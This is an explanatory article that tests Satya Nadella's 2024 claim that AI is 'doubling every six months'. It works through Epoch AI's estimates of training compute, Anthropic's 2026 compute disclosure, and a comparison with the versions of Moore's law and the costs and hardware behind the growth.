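# Satya Nadella's 2024 claim that AI is doubling every six months

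## What did Nadella say, and what was supposed to be doubling?

Satya Nadella, the chairman and chief executive of Microsoft, gave the opening keynote at Build, the company's annual developer conference, on 21 May 2024. He compared progress in artificial intelligence with Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years, and suggested that AI was now moving faster, doubling every six months. Trade journalists quoted the line the same day, and Nadella repeated it on at least four other occasions over the following year. He did not say at Build what was doubling, and whether the claim is true depends on that.

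### The wording

Nadella said he often asks himself what is driving the changes in computing and always comes back to "scaling laws". According to Microsoft's transcript, *Microsoft Build 2024* (Nadella, 2024), he credited the scaling laws of deep neural networks (the many-layered statistical models behind current AI) with driving an "intelligence revolution", much as Moore's law helped to drive the information revolution. He gave some of the credit to model architecture and to new ways of using and generating data. He said Moore's law was "probably more stable", scaling at "maybe 15 months, 18 months", while now there are "these things that are scaling every six months or doubling every six months".

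Nadella did not specify compute or capability. The nearest noun that "these things" could refer to is the scaling laws, but a law is not a quantity, so it cannot double. "Scaling every six months" is not a rate because it includes no factor, and the second half of the phrase sounds as if he was correcting himself as he spoke. He gave no start date or source.

### Compute, scaling laws and doubling times

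Developers train a model by running an enormous number of arithmetic steps on specialised chips. Each step, such as multiplying two numbers, is a floating-point operation, or FLOP. A model's training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train it. Compute is an input to training, whereas capability is what the finished model can do, such as pass an exam or write a working program.

A scaling law connects the two. Slashdot's *Microsoft CTO Kevin Scott Thinks LLM 'Scaling Laws' Will Hold Despite Criticism* has a plain description of the idea, which OpenAI researchers explored in 2020: language models tend to improve predictably as developers give them more parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), more data and more compute. "Improve" usually means that the model's loss falls, loss being its average error in predicting text. For compute alone, a simple version of the law is

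L(C) = E + A × C^(−b)

where L is the loss, C is training compute, E is the error that no amount of compute removes, and A and b are constants that researchers fit to their experiments.

This formula gives the expected loss when a developer doubles the compute, but it doesn't include time. Time affects the result only through C, which grows as fast as companies can pay for and obtain chips. So a claim that a scaling law "doubles every six months" needs a second claim about how quickly developers are adding compute.

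Doubling the compute does not double the performance, either. If the exponent b is 0.05, an illustrative value, doubling the compute multiplies the removable part of the error by 2^(−0.05), or about 0.97, a cut of about 3%. A small cut in error may still come with a large change in what a model can do, but the formula does not show whether it will.

Researchers usually report growth per year, whereas Nadella spoke of months per doubling. The conversion is short. If a quantity grows by a factor g each year, then after T months it has grown by g^(T/12). Setting that equal to 2 and taking logarithms gives

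T = 12 × ln 2 / ln g

Doubling every six months means growing 4x a year, while doubling every 18 months means growing about 1.6x a year. Over ten years, the 18-month pace multiplies a quantity by about a hundred and the six-month pace by about a million.

### The case for compute

The six-month figure is the best clue to what was supposed to be doubling. In *Training compute of frontier AI models*, Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps a database of AI models, estimates that the training compute of notable models grew 4.1x a year from 2010 to May 2024. By the formula above, that is a doubling every 5.9 months.

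There is also some evidence that Nadella had seen this trend. In July 2024 Naoki Sato gave a talk on the Build announcements to a machine-learning meetup. The first slide of *Microsoft Build 2024 Updates* (Sato, 2024) is titled "Scaling laws" and shows an Epoch AI chart of training compute since 1950. The chart labels growth as 1.4x a year before the deep learning era, which begins around 2010 on the chart, and 4.1x a year since.

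After the scaling laws, the rest of Sato's deck follows the order of Nadella's keynote: customer stories, the new AI features in Windows, data centre investments, chips from Nvidia and AMD, OpenAI's GPT-4o, Microsoft's small Phi-3 models, the partnership with Khan Academy, and Azure AI Studio. It looks very much as if Sato reused the keynote's slides. But the transcript doesn't show the slides, so we can only infer that this chart was on the screen behind Nadella.

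The link is firmer for Ignite, Microsoft's conference for business customers and IT staff, held six months later. *Microsoft Ignite 2024 Update 1* (2024), a slide deck from the Japanese industry group AIxIoTビジネス共創ラボ, opens with a newer version of the same chart, now showing 1.5x and 4.2x a year. The next slide plots the score of OpenAI's o1 model on a mathematics competition against the compute it used while answering. Nadella's Ignite speech covered the same two topics in the same order. Epoch AI's *2024 Impact Report* also lists Nadella among the technology leaders who cited its data that year, and its notable mentions include Ignite but not Build.

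The chart's older growth rate of 1.4x a year means doubling about every 25 months, much slower than the 15 to 18 months Nadella gave for the older pace. If the chart was his source for the new figure, he took the old one from somewhere else, presumably one of the popular versions of Moore's law.

### The case for capability

Right after mentioning the doubling, Nadella turned to what models can do. He said the scaling laws had produced a new kind of user interface that handles speech, images and video; a memory that retains context; and new abilities to reason and plan. A developer in the hall who ignored the chart or never saw it would naturally have thought he meant that AI was becoming twice as capable every six months.

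This reading has a problem, because Nadella didn't say how to measure any of those abilities. Nobody can say what twice as much planning would be without first choosing a test.

Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, showed a growth graph at the same conference that day and, like Nadella, left the vertical axis vague. The Decoder's *Microsoft is either careless or just promised an extremely capable OpenAI model* (2024) took the graph at face value as a promise that a model many times more capable than GPT-4 would appear that year, and asked whether Microsoft had thought about what the graph implied.

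Nadella may also have meant cost or speed. Later in the keynote he said that GPT-4 had become 12 times cheaper and 6 times faster since its launch. OpenAI launched GPT-4 in March 2023, 14 months earlier, so on those figures its speed doubled about every 5.4 months and its price halved about every 3.9 months. The speed figure is close to six months, but this is probably a coincidence, because he attributed both gains to better systems engineering and did not connect them with scaling laws.

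The six months very likely came from the trend in training compute, because the number matches and the slides are consistent with that. Nadella then used the figure to introduce a list of things that models can do, so he seems to have offered the growth rate of training compute as the explanation for those abilities.

### How the line changed in the retelling

Journalists handled the gap in different ways. Channel Futures' *Nadella at Microsoft Build* (2024) printed the doubling sentence in full without comment. CRN's *Microsoft Build 2024* (2024) supplied a subject. It compared Gordon Moore's two-year doubling of transistors with a "DNN scaling law" that "sees" a doubling every six months, which makes the doubling a property of the law itself. This is the hardest version in circulation to defend, because the law has no time variable. CRN also cut the words "scaling every six months or" from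 its longer quotation, so the line reads more smoothly than Nadella's spoken version.

By 24 October 2024, Nadella was naming the quantity himself. In the Berlin speech by Nadella and Spataro (2024), *AI Tour Keynote*, he said that "performance" was doubling every six months, and moments later he gave the same period for "tokens or performance per dollar per watt". A token is a short piece of text that a model reads or writes, so this second quantity measures how cheaply and efficiently a data centre can run AI. Nadella attributed the pace to a combination of compute, better use of data and changes to algorithms. If "performance" includes the gains from data and algorithms, it is broader than training compute, and there is no reason to expect both to double at the same rate.

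In *Ignite Keynote* on 19 November, Nadella (2024) again spoke of performance, saying that it had doubled every 18 months under Moore's law and was now doubling "every six months or so" with AI. If the Japanese deck is a fair guide to his slides, the chart behind him showed compute rather than performance.

Computer Weekly's *Microsoft Ignite* then changed "performance" to "AI capabilities" in its headline. It also moved a full stop in Nadella's quotation. In the transcript, "With AI" begins the sentence about six months, because Nadella was contrasting AI with chips. In the magazine's version, those words end the previous sentence, so AI itself seems to have doubled every 18 months in the past and to have sped up since.

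Nadella's wording came closest to describing compute in Bangalore on 7 January 2025, when he spoke of a "doubling of capacity" that had gone from every 18 months to every six (Nadella, 2025, *AI Tour Keynote*). He tied it to pretraining, the first and longest stage of training a language model, and called it Moore's law at work again. He said the change began in 2010 with deep neural networks, continued with graphics chips, and perhaps picked up again with the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, because it spreads efficiently over many chips. The steep part of Epoch AI's chart also begins in 2010. "Capacity" is a loose word, but he was describing how developers came to use more computation.

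Less than four months later, on an earnings call on 30 April 2025, Nadella made an outright claim about capability. He told investors that "model capabilities are doubling in performance every six months" (Microsoft, 2025) and credited several compounding scaling laws. He again named no test. Laptop Mag's *Microsoft CEO brags, AI model performance is "doubling every 6 months"* narrowed the claim to Microsoft's own models, a restriction he had not made.

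Microsoft had used more concrete units on the January call. It said that when running models, it typically saw more than twice the performance for the price with each generation of hardware, and more than ten times with each generation of models, thanks to better software. Neither figure can be converted to a doubling time in months, because a generation has no fixed length.

### His caveats, and what he stresses now

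Nadella did not present the doubling as a certainty. At Ignite, he addressed the public debate then under way over whether scaling had "hit the wall". He said scaling laws are "not physical laws" but empirical observations, like Moore's law, and that some scepticism is healthy because it pushes people to find new model designs, data and systems. In Bangalore, he said he expected the laws to keep working but to "become harder" as datasets, models and the engineering problems around them grow.

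In both speeches he also pointed to a new scaling law for inference-time compute (he also called it test-time compute), which is the computation a model uses to work on an answer after training is over. His example was OpenAI's o1, which does better on hard problems when it can use more computation. This makes his original sentence harder to interpret, because training compute, the quantity that best fits "six months", doesn't account for any progress that comes from computation at the time of use.

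By late 2026 Nadella's emphasis had moved. Constantin (2026) reports in *Satya Nadella's two frontiers of intelligence essay turns to AI costs* that Nadella told the podcast 20VC in October he had been wrong to expect alignment, the problem of making models behave as people intend, to come with scale. In *The Two Frontiers of Intelligence*, published on 6 December, Nadella (2026) separated the frontier of building intelligence from the frontier of building with it, and focused mostly on the second. He draws on the economist George Stigler, who argued in 1961 that each further search for information brings a smaller return, so there is a best amount of searching. Nadella wants firms to treat AI the same way and ask "how much intelligence the task is worth".

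He writes that a more capable model already brings little extra return on many well-defined business tasks. One example is a system for processing trade claims that Unilever, the consumer goods company, built with Microsoft. The team started with a frontier model, collected data and built a benchmark, then tuned open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, until they achieved comparable results at a fraction of the cost. He points out that trade claims do not become more complex when a new frontier model comes out. For such work, a lower price for existing capability would matter more to the customer than another doubling of capability.

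## Did training compute double every six months?

Training compute roughly doubled every six months until May 2024, by most ways of choosing which models to count. It grew 4.1x a year across all of Epoch AI's notable models, which fits Nadella's figure, and at a similar rate for the largest models. Growth since then is harder to judge because the leading developers keep their numbers secret and one of them, Anthropic, now reports that outside estimates have been too high.

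### How Epoch AI estimates compute and fits a trend

According to *Data on AI Models*, Epoch AI takes a model's training compute from the developer's publication where it can. Otherwise, it usually works out the figure in one of two ways.

One way starts from the model's size and its training data. A standard language model needs about six operations per parameter for each token of training text, so its training compute is roughly

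C = 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, has 175 billion parameters, and OpenAI trained it on about 300 billion tokens. That comes to 3.2 × 10^23 FLOP, or 3.2e23 in the usual shorthand.

The other way to estimate training compute is to multiply the number of chips by their top speed, the training time, and the share of that speed they reach in practice. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites leaked data suggesting that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on around 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. An A100 performs at most 312 trillion operations a second in the number format usually used for training at the time. If the chips ran at a third of that speed for 95 days, the total would be 2.1e25 FLOP, close to Epoch AI's estimate of 2e25.

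Some entries rest on much less evidence. For Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Epoch AI used a comment that training cost "a few tens of millions of dollars" to estimate 3.4e25 FLOP, with a range from 1.1e25 to 1.0e26. For Claude Opus 4, it compared the model with others and estimated 1.5e26 FLOP.

Epoch labels each record by how far off it may be in either direction. "Confident" means within a factor of 3, "likely" within 10 and "speculative" within 30. The Opus 4 figure is speculative. If compute doubles every six months, a threefold error equals nine or ten months of growth, and a thirtyfold error equals almost two and a half years.

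The researchers plot the logarithm of each model's compute against its publication date and fit a straight line. A straight line on this scale means that compute grows by the same factor each year, and the slope of 0.61 powers of ten a year equals growth of 4.1x a year. They then randomly resample their list of models 1,000 times and refit the line each time to measure how much the slope depends on which models are included.

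Random errors in single records barely affect a long trend. At 4.1x a year, compute grew by a factor of several hundred million between 2010 and May 2024, so even a tenfold error in one model's estimate would barely change the slope of the trend line. But resampling can't detect an error that many recent records share. If the estimates for the newest models were mostly too high, the line would be too steep and the interval around it would look just as narrow.

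### Earlier estimates: 3.4 months and 5.6 months

A shorter doubling time became well known first. In 2018, *AI and Compute*, by Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez of OpenAI, found that training compute had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, or grown about 11.5x a year. The estimate was based on only 15 systems.

Sevilla, Heim and colleagues collected 123 milestone systems going back to 1952 in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (2022). They estimated a doubling time of 5.6 months for 2010 to 2022, with an interval from 5.0 to 6.2, based on 98 models. The two results differ widely when compounded over six years, since doubling every 3.4 months multiplies compute by more than two million and doubling every 5.6 months multiplies it by about 7,400.

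Sevilla and colleagues also had to explain a result that suggested slower growth. In 2021, Alex Lyzhov added seven newer models to OpenAI's list and argued that growth had stalled after 2018, with a doubling time of over two years. GPT-3, the most compute-intensive model of 2020, used only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing program from 2017.

They attribute this to both earlier analyses using few models and assuming a single trend, when there may have been two. From late 2015, starting with AlphaGo, large companies began training a small group of models with far more compute than the rest of the field. Compute doubled only about every 10 months within that group of 16 models, while it continued to double every five to six months for ordinary models. A small sample that starts with ordinary models and ends with the larger ones will show very fast growth, and one that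 starts and ends with the larger models will show slow growth.

This is plausible, but Sevilla and colleagues admit that they first sorted the models into two groups by intuition and justified the split afterwards. They also say the slower growth among the largest models may be noise. The slower growth still matters for Nadella's claim, because his audience would have had the largest models in mind.

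### How the choice of models changes the answer

Epoch AI returned to the question in 2024 with three times as many estimates. It dropped the intuitive grouping and defined frontier models as those among the ten largest by training compute when they came out. In the table, the first three rows come from the work of 2018 and 2022, the next seven from the 2024 update, and the last from a summary on Epoch's website in September 2026. Brackets show intervals, which are 90% intervals from the fourth row down. Conversions between growth factors and doubling times use the formula given earlier.

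| Models | Period | Growth per year | Doubling time in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 15 systems | 2012–2018 | 11.5x | 3.4 |
| 98 milestone models | 2010–2022 | 4.4x (3.8–5.3) | 5.6 (5.0–6.2) |
| 16 large-scale models | late 2015–2022 | 2.3x (1.6–2.9) | 9.9 (7.7–17.1) |
| Notable models | 2010–May 2024 | 4.1x (3.7–4.6) | 5.9 (5.5–6.4) |
| Notable models, recent part only | Feb 2022–May 2024 | 4.4x (1.5–11.8) | 5.6 (3.4–20.5) |
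| Frontier models | 2010–May 2024 | 5.3x (4.9–5.7) | 5.0 (4.8–5.2) |
| Frontier models, without AlphaGo outliers | 2018–May 2024 | 4.2x (3.6–4.9) | 5.8 (5.2–6.5) |
| Frontier models, with AlphaGo outliers | 2018–May 2024 | 3.3x (2.8–4.1) | 7.0 (5.9–8.1) |
| Notable language models | June 2017–May 2024 | 9.5x (7.4–12.2) | 3.7 (3.3–4.2) |
| Ten largest language models | mid-2020–May 2024 | 5.0x (3.1–7.3) | 5.2 (4.2–7.4) |
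| Frontier language models | since 2020 | 5x (4–6) | 5.2 (4.6–6.0) |

The fastest growth rate in Epoch's data, 9.5x a year for language models, mostly reflects language models catching up with the largest AI models. In 2017 they used comparatively little training compute, but by around the time of GPT-3, the largest language models used as much as any AI model. After that, their training compute could grow only as fast as the frontier, at about 5x a year.

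In the frontier rows, the growth rate after 2018 depends on whether two models, AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, are included. Both used enormous amounts of compute for 2017, mostly to play simulated games that served as training data. Epoch considers them atypical of modern machine learning and leaves them out. Including them raises the starting level for the later period, which lowers its growth rate from 4.2x to 3.3x a year.

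Both of those figures assume that growth changed speed at one date without a jump in level. When Epoch also allowed a jump, recent growth was 4.8x a year without the AlphaGo models and 4.4x with them. The same data therefore give doubling times for the recent frontier from 5.3 to 7.0 months, depending on choices that a reasonable analyst could make either way. Epoch recommends a rounded estimate of 4x to 5x a year.

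Six months falls inside that spread, and Nadella's number was a fair summary of the published evidence when he used it. But by using the present tense, he claimed slightly more than the evidence supported. For the 27 months before his speech, the interval for the doubling time runs from 3.4 months to more than 20, so the data could not show that the old pace still held in 2024, though they gave no sign that it had stopped.

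### Running the line forward

Epoch AI checked its growth rate for training compute by extrapolating from GPT-3, which used 3e23 FLOP in May 2020. If compute doubled every six months, or grew 4x a year, it would reach 1e25 FLOP by GPT-4's release in March 2023 and 4e25 by December 2023, when Google announced Gemini Ultra. Epoch estimates that those models used 2e25 and 5e25 FLOP, respectively.

The growth rate was estimated partly from the same models it was meant to predict, which weakens the check. Using only data from before GPT-3, Epoch found that training compute grew 3.2x a year for notable models and 6.9x a year for frontier models. Extrapolating those rates to December 2023 gives predictions from about 2e25 to almost 3e26 FLOP.

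What happened after the speech is a better test, since nobody could have fitted the line to it. Start from Gemini Ultra, at 5e25 FLOP in December 2023, and double every six months. After 19 months, in July 2025, the line stands at

5e25 × 2^(19/6) ≈ 4.5e26

That month, Elon Musk's company xAI released Grok 4, and Epoch AI estimates its training compute at about 5e26. Projecting a six-month doubling from GPT-4 instead gives 5.1e26. The Grok 4 estimate is uncertain, and the match is surely closer than the data can justify, but the largest known training run was still on the six-month trend more than a year after Nadella spoke.

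By September 2026, 33 months after Gemini Ultra, the line reaches about 2.3e27. On 22 September, Epoch's summary still listed Grok 4 as the largest known run, at less than a quarter of that. If no larger run had taken place by then, the record had grown tenfold in 33 months, a doubling time of about 10 months.

There were reasons to expect growth in training compute to pause. Transformer reported in 2025 that GPT-5 had used less pretraining compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, and that Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch, did not expect a new pretraining run of 1e27 FLOP until 2027. Doubling every six months from Gemini Ultra would have produced a run of that size by February 2026. If one comes in January 2027, the earliest month consistent with You's forecast, it will be about 11 months late, and the doubling time since Gemini Ultra will be 8.6 months.

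### Why a missing estimate does not show a missing run

Epoch's summary lists the largest *known* training run. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, notes that the big laboratories usually keep training compute secret for competitive reasons. If a developer trained a model with 3e27 FLOP and published nothing about its size, data or hardware, Epoch would have little data for estimating the compute. If the developer did not release the model, Epoch might have no entry for it.

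The summary may also have been out of date. It dates another finding to the last quarter of 2025, and the largest data centre it lists has the computing power of about 700,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Six weeks later, the largest in Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* was more than twice that size. This newer page gives the same growth rate for frontier language models as the summary, 5x a year since 2020, but a slowdown in the last year would barely change a six-year average.

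The hardware for a much larger run existed. Lee (2025), in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated in December 2025 that the largest site could do that many runs each month. Twenty such runs take about 4e26 FLOP, so in under six months the site could have supplied the 2.3e27 FLOP that the line requires, if its owner had used it for nothing else. The record capacity of a single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. But owners also need their chips for experiments and for serving customers, so capacity sets only an upper limit on what anyone trained.

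Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, examined figures OpenAI published for 13 of its models and found that pretraining loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. More compute lowers the loss, but so do better data and better methods, so the faster decline alone does not show that OpenAI's training runs got bigger.

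### Anthropic's disclosure

On 4 December 2026 Anthropic published a rare figure that outsiders could use to check their estimates of training compute. Jared Kaplan (2026), the company's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models released that year had used less than 1e26 FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier of capability. Kaplan also wrote that public estimates have typically been too high. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) quotes the article as adding that in many cases the models used "considerably less". The post also reports a clarification that the total includes reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, so the figure is not low because that stage was left out.

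Anthropic had hinted at this in March 2025, when it told the business professor Ethan Mollick that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 1e26 FLOP model and that "future models will be much bigger", according to a note that Willison (2025) reproduced. If Epoch's central estimate of 3.4e25 FLOP for that model is right, most of the Claude models of 2026 used less than three times as much training compute.

The disclosure has little direct effect on the trend in the largest runs, because Grok 4 holds the record and is not a Claude model. "Most" also allows for exceptions. In a reply to backslashN, the forum member Vladimir Nesov suggested that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, could be above the line. Nesov's guess of 3e26 for Fable 5.0 would still be below Grok 4.

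Anthropic's statement indirectly casts some doubt on the six-month figure. Epoch AI fits its frontier trend to the top five or ten models, and estimates such as 1.5e26 FLOP for Opus 4 raise the recent end of the line. The statement does not cover Opus 4, which came out in 2025, but that estimate now looks more likely to be too high than too low. Epoch had also projected about 30 models above 1e26 FLOP by the start of 2027, and Claude will contribute fewer of them than expected. How far the correction extends to other companies is unknown. IT之家 reported that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said publicly the same day that the company believes it trains more efficiently than its rivals but cannot see their data. If that belief is right, the rivals' models may well be bigger.

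The most capable models need to be considered separately from the largest, and the disclosure makes a large difference to their trend. When GPT-4 came out in March 2023, it was the most capable model and among the largest, so a single trend could describe both groups. Its 2e25 FLOP, doubled every six months, would have become about 1e27 by January 2026. Some of the Claude models that advanced the frontier in 2026 used less than a tenth of that. This was less than five times GPT-4's compute, at least 34 months later, so the doubling time was more than 14 months. If GPT-4 used only half of what Epoch estimates, the minimum doubling time is still about ten months. Nesov's guess for Fable 5.0 gives a doubling time of more than eight months.

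Josh You estimates in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that the company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, against $433 million in all of 2023. That is growth of about 4x a year, or a doubling every six months. Nadella's number therefore fits Anthropic's total compute spending very well, but it does not fit the compute that went into most of the models the company released in 2026.

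## Is the comparison with Moore's law fair?

Nadella was right that training compute has grown much faster than the number of transistors on a chip. But Moore's law describes how much more a buyer gets for the same money, while most of the growth in training compute came from developers spending more. He also gave a version of Moore's law that Moore never proposed.

### Doubling every 12, 18 or 24 months

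Gordon Moore ran research at the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor and later co-founded Intel. In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (1965), he asked how many components a manufacturer should put on one chip. Adding components makes each one cheaper, until so many chips come out faulty that the cost per component rises again. In 1965, the design with the lowest cost per component had about 50 components. Moore observed that this number had roughly doubled every year and expected it to reach 65,000 by 1975.

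Ten years later, Moore (1975), in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, looked at why the prediction had held. Since 1959, larger chips had contributed a factor of about 20 and finer lines a factor of 32. The remaining factor of about 100 came from what he called "circuit and device cleverness", mostly the removal of wasted space. Together, these factors give 64,000, or about 16 doublings in 16 years. But designers had almost no wasted space left to remove, so Moore expected growth to slow to a doubling every two years by the end of the decade. Moore (2006) wrote in *Moore's Law at 40* that it in fact slowed immediately. He had counted on a new kind of memory chip to keep up the old pace for a few more years, but the chip lost data when radiation hit it.

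Moore denied giving the popular figure of 18 months, telling an interviewer in 1997, "I never said 18 months" (Scientific American's *Gordon E. Moore*). Semiconductor Engineering's *Moore's Law* traces the figure to David House, an Intel executive, around 1975. KidzSearch's *Moore's law*, an online encyclopedia entry, adds that House was talking about computer performance, which can improve faster than the transistor count.

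The table sets these versions beside Nadella's figures and the growth of training compute before 2010.

| Trend | Doubling time in months | Growth per year | Growth over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moore's 1965 prediction | 12 | 2.00x | 1,024x |
| Nadella's lower figure for Moore's law | 15 | 1.74x | 256x |
| House's version, and Nadella's upper figure | 18 | 1.59x | 102x |
| Training compute, 1952–2009 | 21.3 | 1.48x | 50x |
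| Moore's 1975 prediction | 24 | 1.41x | 32x |
| Nadella's figure for AI | 6 | 4.00x | about 1,000,000x |

Nadella's figure of 18 months is House's, and it fits best with Nadella's later speech at Ignite, where he said performance had doubled at that rate. His other figure, 15 months, matches no standard version of Moore's law. Both are shorter than Moore's two-year doubling time for transistor counts after 1975, so Nadella made AI's lead look smaller than it was. Six months is a quarter of two years but a third of 18 months.

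Nadella's two numbers may also have another source. Sevilla and colleagues found that training compute doubled every 21.3 months from 1952 to 2009, but in their conclusion they give the period as 18 months and contrast it with six months after 2010. Nadella may have seen that contrast, although he attributed the older pace to Moore's law.

The 21.3-month estimate rests on only 19 models, and its interval of 16.2 to 31.3 months includes both House's version and Moore's. Adding models from 2010 and 2011 shortens the estimate to 19.6 months. Even with this uncertainty, training compute grew at about the same pace as chips improved for almost six decades. That is what one would expect if researchers used better computers but their budgets changed little. Better chips alone can't explain the faster growth since 2010.

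### More chips, longer runs and faster chips

Moore's law describes how many components manufacturers can put on one chip at the lowest cost per component. Training compute is the amount of computation a developer chooses to use to train a model. A developer can double it by running the same chips for twice as long, without any advance in technology.

Epoch AI fitted a separate growth trend to each of these causes (the number of chips, the length of the training run and the speed of each chip), using the ten largest models at each point since 2018. Brackets in the table show the 10th to 90th percentile range.

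| Cause | Growth per year | Doubling time in months | Share of growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| More chips | 1.69x (1.50–1.91) | 15.9 | about 40% |
| Longer training runs | 1.53x (1.37–1.71) | 19.6 | about 33% |
| Faster chips | 1.41x (1.36–1.48) | 24.2 | about 27% |

Because the three factors multiply, Epoch used logarithms to work out the shares. For the number of chips, the calculation is

ln 1.69 / (ln 1.69 + ln 1.53 + ln 1.41) ≈ 0.4

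The three growth rates multiply to 3.6x a year, less than the 4.2x that Epoch measured directly for the same group. The gap comes from incomplete records, since developers often publish one of these numbers and withhold another. For models with all three numbers, the combined growth is 4.3x. Epoch left out how efficiently developers used their chips because it had data for only 22 models, and their efficiency grew only about 1.1x a year.

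Chip speed therefore doubled about every two years, the pace that Moore predicted in 1975. The match is partly a coincidence, because the speed of an AI chip also depends on its design and the number format it uses. At this pace, nearly three quarters of the growth came from using more chips and running them for longer. The split varies somewhat with the choice of models. Among the five largest, the number of chips accounts for 48% of the growth.

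### How much of the growth was bought

Faster chips usually cost more, so the decomposition does not show how much of the growth developers paid for. That requires the cost of training, which Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) estimated in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* for 45 frontier models released between October 2015 and the end of 2023. For each model, they calculated how much of the hardware's value the final training run used up, based on the price of the chips, servers and networking and on how quickly hardware loses value as newer products come out. They then added the cost of electricity.

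By this measure, training costs grew 2.4x a year from 2016, with a 95% interval from 2.0x to 3.1x. AlphaGo Zero cost about $600,000 in 2017 and GPT-4 about $40 million. Buying the hardware for GPT-4 would have cost about $800 million. The estimate for any one model may be wrong by a factor of three or four, but the growth rate is more reliable. Using cloud rental prices instead gives a similar rate of 2.6x a year.

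If compute grows 4x a year and its cost grows 2.4x, then each dollar must buy about 1.67x more compute every year. In logarithms, the share of the growth that comes from higher spending is

ln 2.4 / ln 4 ≈ 0.63

So developers bought roughly 63% of the six-month doubling with bigger budgets, or between 50% and about 80% given the interval for cost growth. More recent figures are near the top of that range. In November 2026, Epoch AI put growth at 3.5x a year for training costs and 5x a year for the training compute of frontier language models, which makes the share 78%.

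The rest came from cheaper computation, the part that most resembles Moore's law. Epoch AI compared the total computing performance of AI chips sold each quarter with what buyers paid. Since 2023, performance per dollar has grown 49% a year after inflation, with a 90% interval from 36% to 66%. At that rate, a developer with a fixed budget could double its compute about every 21 months, almost exactly the pace at which training compute doubled before 2010.

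Performance per dollar was nearly flat until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The measure multiplies a chip's operations per second by the number of bits in each value, so a chip that does twice as many operations by using half as many bits scores the same. Developers who switch to shorter number formats can therefore gain more compute per dollar than the 49% suggests.

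### The case for the comparison

In Nadella's favour, Moore's law and the growth of training compute are both empirical regularities that companies plan around. Moore told Scientific American that his law had become "a self-fulfilling prophecy", because chip makers knew they had to stay on the curve to compete. *Driving Semiconductor Innovation* (2020), a history of the law at Fairchild and Intel, describes how Moore and his associates deliberately encouraged this. Intel depended on other companies for materials and manufacturing equipment, so they promoted the law across the industry and helped to set up shared roadmaps for new technology.

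Knowing the trend could even speed it up. Chip makers used to bring out a new generation of manufacturing technology every three years. Moore recalled that once they recognised the pattern, they moved to a two-year cycle to get ahead of competitors. AI companies also plan for growth years in advance. OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts of data centre capacity at the end of 2025 and forecast more than ten in 2027.

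Keeping up with Moore's law was also expensive, but the costs rose much more slowly than those of training AI. In 1997 Moore said that a chip factory could cost more than $2.5 billion and that the industry was spending $20 billion to $30 billion a year on research and development. The industry's revenue, which ultimately had to pay for both, grew about a hundredfold from 1968 to 2004, or roughly 14% a year. The cost of training a frontier model grew 140% a year. Chip makers could also sell each new generation to customers who got more transistors for their money, whereas AI developers have had to find a much larger budget for each new record.

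Nadella allowed for some of this when he called Moore's law "probably more stable". He was right that it has lasted longer, but it has been less steady than its reputation suggests. Mollick (2006) points out that glowing descriptions of the law as a stable guide for companies fit poorly with its actual performance, including Moore's own revision after only ten years. *Measuring Moore's Law* also finds that price declines have slowed more recently for memory chips, Intel processors and chips that contract manufacturers make to customers' designs. In 2006 Moore noted that people had applied the term to almost any exponential change in technology, and he was reluctant to narrow it.

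### What the faster growth depends on

Moore foresaw the slowdown in 1975 because he had broken his curve into parts and found that one was running out. The same method works for training compute, where the part most likely to stop growing is the length of training runs. A developer that spends a year training one model has to wait while competitors release products, and better chips and methods may appear before the run ends.

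Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* puts the practical limit on the length of a training run at one year. Run length has been growing by about 1.4x a year, and on that trend it will reach the limit around 2029. If run length then stops growing and nothing else changes, growth in training compute will fall from 4.8x to 3.2x a year, and the doubling time will rise from 5.3 to 7.2 months. The slowdown could come sooner, because in the most aggressive scenario of an earlier Epoch study, it made no sense to train for more than six months.

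Developers could make up for this by using more chips at once. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the performance of the leading AI systems had doubled every nine months. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the largest single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, when it equalled about 80,000 Nvidia H100 chips. By November 2026, Colossus 2, a site in Memphis owned by Musk's SpaceXAI, had reached the equivalent of 1.5 million. The seven-month figure is based on only ten record-holding sites. When Epoch simulated errors in their sizes and opening dates, growth ranged from 2.3x to 5.1x a year, which is equivalent to doubling every 5 to 10 months or so.

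Epoch does not expect a meaningfully larger site until the second half of 2027. Meta's Hyperion should have the computing power of 3.7 million H100 chips by January 2028. If it is then the largest, computing power at the largest site will have doubled about every 11 months since November 2026. Developers can link several sites to get past the limit of one, and Google and OpenAI have already trained Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.5 on more than one cluster. But the world's supply of chips still limits the total.

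The supply of AI computing power is growing more slowly than the leading laboratories' use of it. The computing power of newly sold AI chips has grown about 2.5x a year since 2024, down from roughly 6x in 2023, according to Epoch AI. In 2025, the main bottlenecks were advanced packaging, which joins the parts of an AI chip together, and high-bandwidth memory. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic, were not the constraint.

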